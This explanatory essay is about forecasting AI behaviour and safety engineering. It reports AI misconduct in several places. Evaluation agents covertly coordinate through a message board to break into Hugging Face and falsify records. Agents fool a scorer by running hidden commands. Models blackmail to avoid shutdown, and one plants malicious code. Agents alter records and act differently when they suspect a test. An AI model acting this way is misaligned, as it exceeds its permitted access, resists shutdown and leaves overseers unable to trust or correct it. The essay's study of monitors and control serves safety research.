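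Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. The agents had worked towards long-term goals, sacrificed their own scores for the group and tried to falsify records. She expected that within six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company.

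There were also large differences. The agents were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they wanted power for its own sake. Some refused to take part. OpenAI had also switched off many of the safeguards it uses with customers. It later measured how often the model compromised infrastructure during the same kind of test, and found that the instructions and software from the public ChatGPT service cut the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI designed that measurement after it knew what had gone wrong, so the result can't show how well the same safeguards would work against a failure nobody has seen.

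A safe test of a single agent can miss how it will behave alongside others. An agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems wrote in its reasoning that it should not do so, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and continued. A researcher who had tested the first agent alone might have recorded a refusal. Oberkampf found the same weakness in engineering models, which were often wrong when nobody had tested the processes together.

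The incident also counts against the idea that harm arises only at deployment. OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove the attack, and it was running the evaluation partly to decide what safeguards its products would need. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably answer that giving hundreds of agents a route to the internet is a kind of deployment. But if it is, outsiders have fewer chances to intervene than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, because outsiders didn't know that the agents were running.

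### Do failures show themselves?

An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, during a training run. By 26 May agents had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. In early July the agents' traffic crashed the package server. The staff who dealt with the crash did not know what the message board meant and accidentally wiped it when they rebuilt the server. They restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had built a new board. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, 68 days after the first note.

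The evidence was there all along, which supports people who expect AI failures to give warning, but a warning helps only if somebody recognises it. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning but had not turned them on for these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

That may not always work. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. The cases were small, and the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, but people read the same records. The investigators also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Cotra doubts that people will get such a clear warning again, because agents that set out to fool human investigators could hide far more.

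This matters most for plans that rely on correction. Anthropic's essay *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes that even if nobody can solve alignment, developers can catch misaligned models and fix them. The plan works only if developers can detect failures and fix their causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called for independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would reliably address it.

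Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, thinks that talk of rogue machines distracts from the real problem. In *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she argues that very basic engineering practices would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI replies, in effect, that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents combined flaws nobody knew about. But a sandbox with no connection to a shared server would have kept the agents apart whatever they were trying to do. Like a limit on how hot a reactor's fuel can get, this isolation would have worked without an accurate model of the agents' behaviour. Isolation would be harder to use for an AI whose owner wants it to run a company.

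OpenAI paused some of its training, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. Staff must now stop any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Defenders of iterative deployment can argue that the failure was survivable and that OpenAI learned a great deal from it. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that it was survivable because the agents were too weak to do worse, and that OpenAI had not foreseen the risk and so had not chosen to take it.

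A much simpler prediction would have been enough to warn OpenAI. OpenAI intended the agents to be isolated, so the expected number of messages between them was zero. The note on 12 May contradicted that prediction two months before the attack, while the harm was still negligible. Under a rule like the one for Fermi's control rod, OpenAI would have stopped that training run until somebody could explain the note.

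## What can be predicted about an AI system before it is used

OpenAI could have predicted that its agents would exchange no messages even if it had known nothing about them, because they were isolated. But predicting what an AI system will do requires a model of the system itself. Developers can predict quite accurately how well a new language model will predict text. They are much worse at predicting what it will be able to do, and worse still at predicting how it will behave.

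### Scaling laws

A language model is a neural network, so its behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text.

Developers score these predictions with a quantity called loss, or log-perplexity, which is lower when the predictions are better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given "I really like" and assigns some probability to "chocolate". The developer takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability, does the same for every other token in the test text, and averages the results. If a model gave two correct tokens probabilities of 50% and 25%, the negative logarithms would be 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss would be 1.04.

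Loss falls smoothly as models get bigger and train on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted this formula to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer who knows how much computing power is available can choose N and D and calculate the loss. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model was, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.

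| Parameters | Training tokens | Arithmetic operations | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 14 billion | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 2.68 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | 2.18 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 1.94 |

Each row represents a hundred times as much computing power as the one above it, and the improvement shrinks each time. The largest models used to derive the formula had about 16 billion parameters, so the last row is an extrapolation.

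Developers rely on such extrapolations when they spend money. According to *Scaling Laws*, an online textbook chapter, they fit a curve to small runs and then commit a year of computer time on the basis of that curve. For GPT-4, released in 2023, OpenAI fitted a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and, shortly after the main run began, predicted its final loss very accurately. The prediction concerned a named quantity and came before the result, so it met the standard for a blind prediction.

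Scaling laws are fitted curves, with no reliable theory behind them comparable to the balance of forces in a tower. They have held over an unusually wide range, but only for a fixed method of training. OpenAI recently published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own computer code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Extending the old trend by a year would have predicted only about a seventh of the improvement that the new rate implies.

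The scaling laws predict loss from computing power, not how fast companies will buy computers or improve their methods, so this doesn't refute them. The sample of code was also small. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph may be an artefact of the measurement.

### Why loss does not determine abilities

For safety, the important things to predict are whether a model can, for example, break into computers or speed up AI research, and whether it will do so against people's wishes. How well it predicts text does not directly affect safety.

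In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed loss as a shared yardstick for AI companies. He wants them to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a stated standard. Each limit would work like a hold point in a reactor's start-up.

A model's loss is related to its abilities, but it is hard to predict those abilities from the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's code, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 47% for the correct token. That increase gave no reason to expect new mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a post that Mowshowitz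 quotes, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Pachocki expects the next burst of new abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks this burst could include breakthroughs in the algorithms for training AI, perhaps as early as 2027. The prediction is useful because it could turn out to be wrong, though "breakthrough" would need a definition before anyone could score it.

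Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of an influential 2020 paper on scaling laws, welcomed the proposal but listed three drawbacks. The most important is that loss measures only pretraining. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains, developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and teaches it to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. Two models with the same loss can come out of this stage with very different abilities. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists some of Kaplan's figures, with scores from Anthropic's internal index of ability:

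| Model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan's other two drawbacks concern how companies might respond to a limit. First, they could make the loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any test text containing a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. Second, companies might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), reports his evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises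 contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss as part of a wider agreement. They think auditors would catch the cruder tricks, and that an incomplete limit would be better than none. Kaplan would also track a finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are much closer to the quantities of interest, but developers can measure them only after training the model.

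Forecasts of AI abilities have had some success at predicting broad test scores. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) extended the trend in a general measure of ability, then used an S-shaped curve to convert that measure into a score on a particular test. It forecast that by the start of 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87% of the problems in a well-known set of real programming tasks. The best published score was about 81%. The method requires earlier models that have solved some of the tasks, so it can't forecast an ability that no model has begun to show.

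### Forecasting rare behaviour

A company may test a model on a few thousand requests and then release it to answer billions a day, so a behaviour that never appeared in the tests can appear often in use. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 answers without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, which still allows 300 failures in the next 100,000 answers.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from the same number of requests. A language model's output is partly random, so a request that gets a refusal today may get a harmful answer on the five-hundredth attempt. Jones and colleagues measure the probability, p, that each request in the test produces a harmful answer, even when p is tiny. Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest p, so they study how the highest p grows with the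 number of requests.

Here is an invented example that follows the pattern they found:

| Request | −ln p | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 10 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| Worst of 100 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Worst of 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| Worst of 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| Worst of 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

Each time the number of requests rises tenfold, −ln p halves. A developer with 1,000 test requests could measure the first three rows and calculate the last two. If the pattern held for all requests, testing one answer to each of the 1,000 would have about a 91% chance of finding nothing harmful, but 100,000 requests would produce about nine harmful answers.

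Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, provides some support for the extrapolation. It shows that the highest values in a large sample tend to follow one of a few patterns, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. Jones and colleagues assume one of these patterns and fit it to the ten highest values in the test.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each substance, another model wrote 100,000 requests. The researchers used a small part of these for the test and the rest to represent public use. When they predicted the worst of 90,000 requests from 900, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes and models, forecasts were this close 72% of the time. The average error was about a factor of 50, which suggests that some forecasts were far off.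 The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a standard bell curve did so in 72%.

Most of these experiments measured the chance that the AI would produce one exact harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate that quickly. In a smaller and more realistic trial, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

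Jones and colleagues also tried using the method to predict a model's behavior. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave the model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecast of the highest chance of a bad answer was off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had led the model to prefer the bad answer. They acknowledge that a model may act differently in open-ended work than when answering multiple-choice questions.

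The method extrapolates only from fewer requests to more requests of the same kind. It assumes that public use resembles the test, but attackers change their requests to suit the model, and users give new models new jobs. A test of single requests would not have included one agent posting "GO" and a deadline for another, so extrapolating from it would not have forecast the attack on Hugging Face.

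Within that limit, a developer could use the method for something like the start-up in Chicago, releasing a model to a small group, tracking the highest p as use grows, and comparing it with the forecast before admitting more people. Jones and colleagues suggest this approach, since data from real use would also make the test more like public use.

### Whether good conduct carries over

Developers train models to behave well in some situations and hope they will also behave well in others. This is also an extrapolation, and nobody has a formula for it.

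Anthropic's work on blackmail shows that a good test score can be misleading. In 2025 its researchers reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional story to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to correct this behavior in older Claude models. Training on situations much like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. The researchers had in effect fitted the model to the test, so the score was no longer a good measure of how the model would behave in other situations.

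Training on different material worked better. When Kutasov and colleagues taught a model to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas, its misconduct in the fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AI, and on documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why, also helped. Because the training did not resemble the test, the improvement is good evidence that the training carried over to new situations. But the researchers found out which training would carry over by trying it, and could not have calculated the result beforehand.

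Other experiments show how much the effect of training depends on what a model learned earlier. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about the principles behind good behaviour, then gave both identical training in that behaviour. The models ended up with different values. An engineer who knew only about the later training could not have predicted the difference. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which training on documents about misbehaving AI increased misbehaviour.

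*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models, reported that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the result on ethical advice, because that result concerned one kind of test. After the progress on blackmail, Anthropic researchers looked at other simulated workplaces and found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

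### Tests that the system recognises

A language model may respond differently if it recognises a test, unlike a steel beam, which bends the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before their release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one such test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

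The 3/n rule shows how much weaker test evidence could be if a model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 tests but suspects a test in 960 of them. If all 1,000 count, the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. If only the other 40 count, the limit rises to about 7%. Excluding all 960 is probably too strict, since a model that suspects a test may still act as it normally would. But developers need some evidence that it does, which more tests of the same kind will not provide.

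cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic has not published this evidence for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's investigators used tools that read a model's internal state, and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts. The figure for its predecessors was between 32% and 36%. cheema's complaint is that Anthropic did not estimate how much the choices changed, or whether they changed for the better.

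In July 2026, the AI model Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project during an AISI hacking test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation.

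If a model recognises that it is being tested, a good result is weaker evidence that it will behave well in use, though a bad result still counts against it. Developers can make tests more realistic, or reduce the model's internal signals associated with being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. The second approach works only if they have found the right signals, so it also needs to be validated.

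### Reasoning about systems that nobody can build yet

Some researchers have tried to predict AI behaviour from theory instead of tests. *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) borrows a method from spaceflight called exploratory engineering, which uses known principles to work out what machines beyond present technology could do. In 1903, for example, the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used known physics to show that a liquid-fuelled rocket could reach space, decades before anyone could build one.

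For AI, much of this work starts with AIXI, an ideal agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI uses unlimited computing power to consider every computable explanation of its observations, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No real machine could run it, but mathematicians can prove things about it and variants of it. In 2011 Ring and Orseau imagined giving such agents a "delusion box" that could change what they observed. An agent built to maximise its reward signal would use the box to give itself high rewards and ignore the outside world. Hibbard later showed that an agent could avoid this if its goals referred to its model of the world instead of the signal.

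The main objection to studying idealised agents is that nobody builds AI this way. A language model has no explicit goal for a theorist to write down, and its computing power is limited. The reply is that an idealised agent can reveal failures that more intelligence will not cure. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to fool a scorer behaved somewhat like an agent with a delusion box. But the theory did not predict when such failures would happen, how often they would happen, or that message boards would be involved, so it was useful mainly for identifying what kind of failure to look for.

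### World models, specifications and verifiers

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a far more ambitious plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want developers to prove that an AI system is safe to a stated degree, using three components:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
2. A safety specification states, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable.
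3. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose an AI system controls batteries that help balance an electricity grid. The world model describes how the grid's frequency responds when a battery charges or discharges, and how demand may vary. The specification requires the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. The verifier then proves, for example, that the chance of leaving that range in any hour is below one in a million. If the AI proposes an action that the verifier can't approve, a simpler controller takes over.

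A proof about an AI's actions on a power grid has the same structure as a prediction from a reliable theory, and the physics of grids is well understood. The proof can cover the actions one at a time, so nobody has to understand how the AI works internally. Finding the proofs may become the easiest part, since AI can now solve open mathematical problems.

Critics object mainly to the world model, because a proof can verify the mathematics but can't show that the model matches reality. The chance that the model omits something important could easily exceed a proven risk of one in a billion. For an assistant that talks to millions of people, nobody can write the world model or the specification, because the model would have to describe how people respond to advice and the specification would have to define harm.

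Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can be made conservative by covering a range of possibilities where knowledge is poor, much as a p-box does. They also rank possible versions of each component from weak to strong, so that developers can benefit from partial progress. Their reply is persuasive for power grids and other systems with measurable limits, but much less so for general-purpose AI, where a world model conservative enough to be right might rule out nearly every action.

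ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the idea. The original plan had three parts: mathematical tools for writing and checking models, AI that could use those tools, and trials in areas such as energy. By late 2025, ARIA had apparently dropped its plan to fund a dedicated laboratory for the AI part, because general-purpose models were improving so quickly, and had shifted its focus to the tools.

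### Calculating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, wants to predict what a network will do by analysing its weights instead of running it many times. Consider a network that misbehaves only when 30 internal signals are all on, and suppose that each is on half the time. If the signals are independent, the chance of misbehaviour is

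0.5³⁰ ≈ 0.000000001

or about one in a billion. A tester would have to run the network about a billion times to see it once, while someone who understood the mechanism could find the answer with a single calculation.

The result depends heavily on the signals being independent. If one feature of the input switches all 30 on together, the network misbehaves half the time. ARC's researchers therefore start by assuming independence and revise the estimate whenever they find a connection between signals. Their estimates are weaker than proofs, since an unnoticed connection can make them wrong, but proofs about large networks are usually infeasible.

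Wu and Hilton (2024) tested some estimates of this kind in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They tried to predict how often very small language models, with one to four layers, would produce a particular token that appeared less than once in 100,000 times. Estimates that extrapolated from the network's internal activity were more accurate than simple sampling. Sampling that searched for inputs likely to produce the token was more accurate still.

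The obvious objection is that leading AI models are too large to explain completely. In early 2026 ARC published a set of tiny networks to challenge other researchers. ARC could fully explain one with 10 parameters but only partly explain one with 432, while leading models have many billions. Larger organisations have moved away from seeking complete explanations. Lindsey describes how Anthropic's team turned from trying to understand networks fully towards monitoring and investigating misconduct, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar change at Google DeepMind.

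ARC replies that an estimate only needs to be more accurate than sampling that uses the same amount of computation, which is easier than giving people a full explanation. If researchers could also build the estimate alongside the network during training, they would never have to decipher the finished network. Such an estimate could cover behaviour that no test had triggered, which would make it the closest thing AI has to the neutron equations. This is still a research programme, with results only on toy networks.

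### Safety cases

A safety case can combine several incomplete kinds of evidence. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four arguments that an AI developer might use:

- The system is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- The system could, but controls such as monitoring and isolation would stop it.
- The system could get past the controls, but it is trustworthy and will not try.
- The developer may rely on the judgment of other AI systems that have proved to be credible advisers.

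The argument from inability, that a model cannot do serious harm, is the easiest to support, and it provides a safety margin. If experts think a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and it completes 20%, the margin is 40 percentage points. That figure is accurate only if the test brought out everything the model can do, and the margin shrinks with each new generation of models. Arguments from trustworthiness currently have the weakest support because they depend on good behaviour continuing in new situations and on the model not recognising when it is being tested.

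Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have worked for decades on the safety of conventional computer systems, doubt that developers can make a strong case that the AI itself is dependable. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they explain that engineers must thoroughly understand a critical component's behaviour to certify it, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards that engineers do understand, an approach similar to the British nuclear guidelines on software.

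But a guard often needs AI too. A guard that stops a self-driving car from hitting a cyclist has to recognise the cyclist, and only machine learning does that well. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and suggest using several different methods of perception, so that one mistake is less likely to defeat them all, and splitting driving into many narrow situations that engineers can test separately. Both measures reduce the trust placed in any one component, although different systems trained on similar data may still make the same mistakes.

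Safety cases also have a poor record when people write them to justify a decision already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for so long, and had left many hazards unresolved.

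Bloomfield and Rushby's version of a safety case requires its writers to look for "defeaters", which are reasons why a step in the argument might be false, and to record how they dealt with each one. In OpenAI's hacking test, the agents' shared package server would have been a defeater for the claim that they were isolated, and an engineer could have found it in a network diagram. Guards would be harder to design for agents that ran a company, because the guards would have to distinguish honest payments from fraudulent ones.
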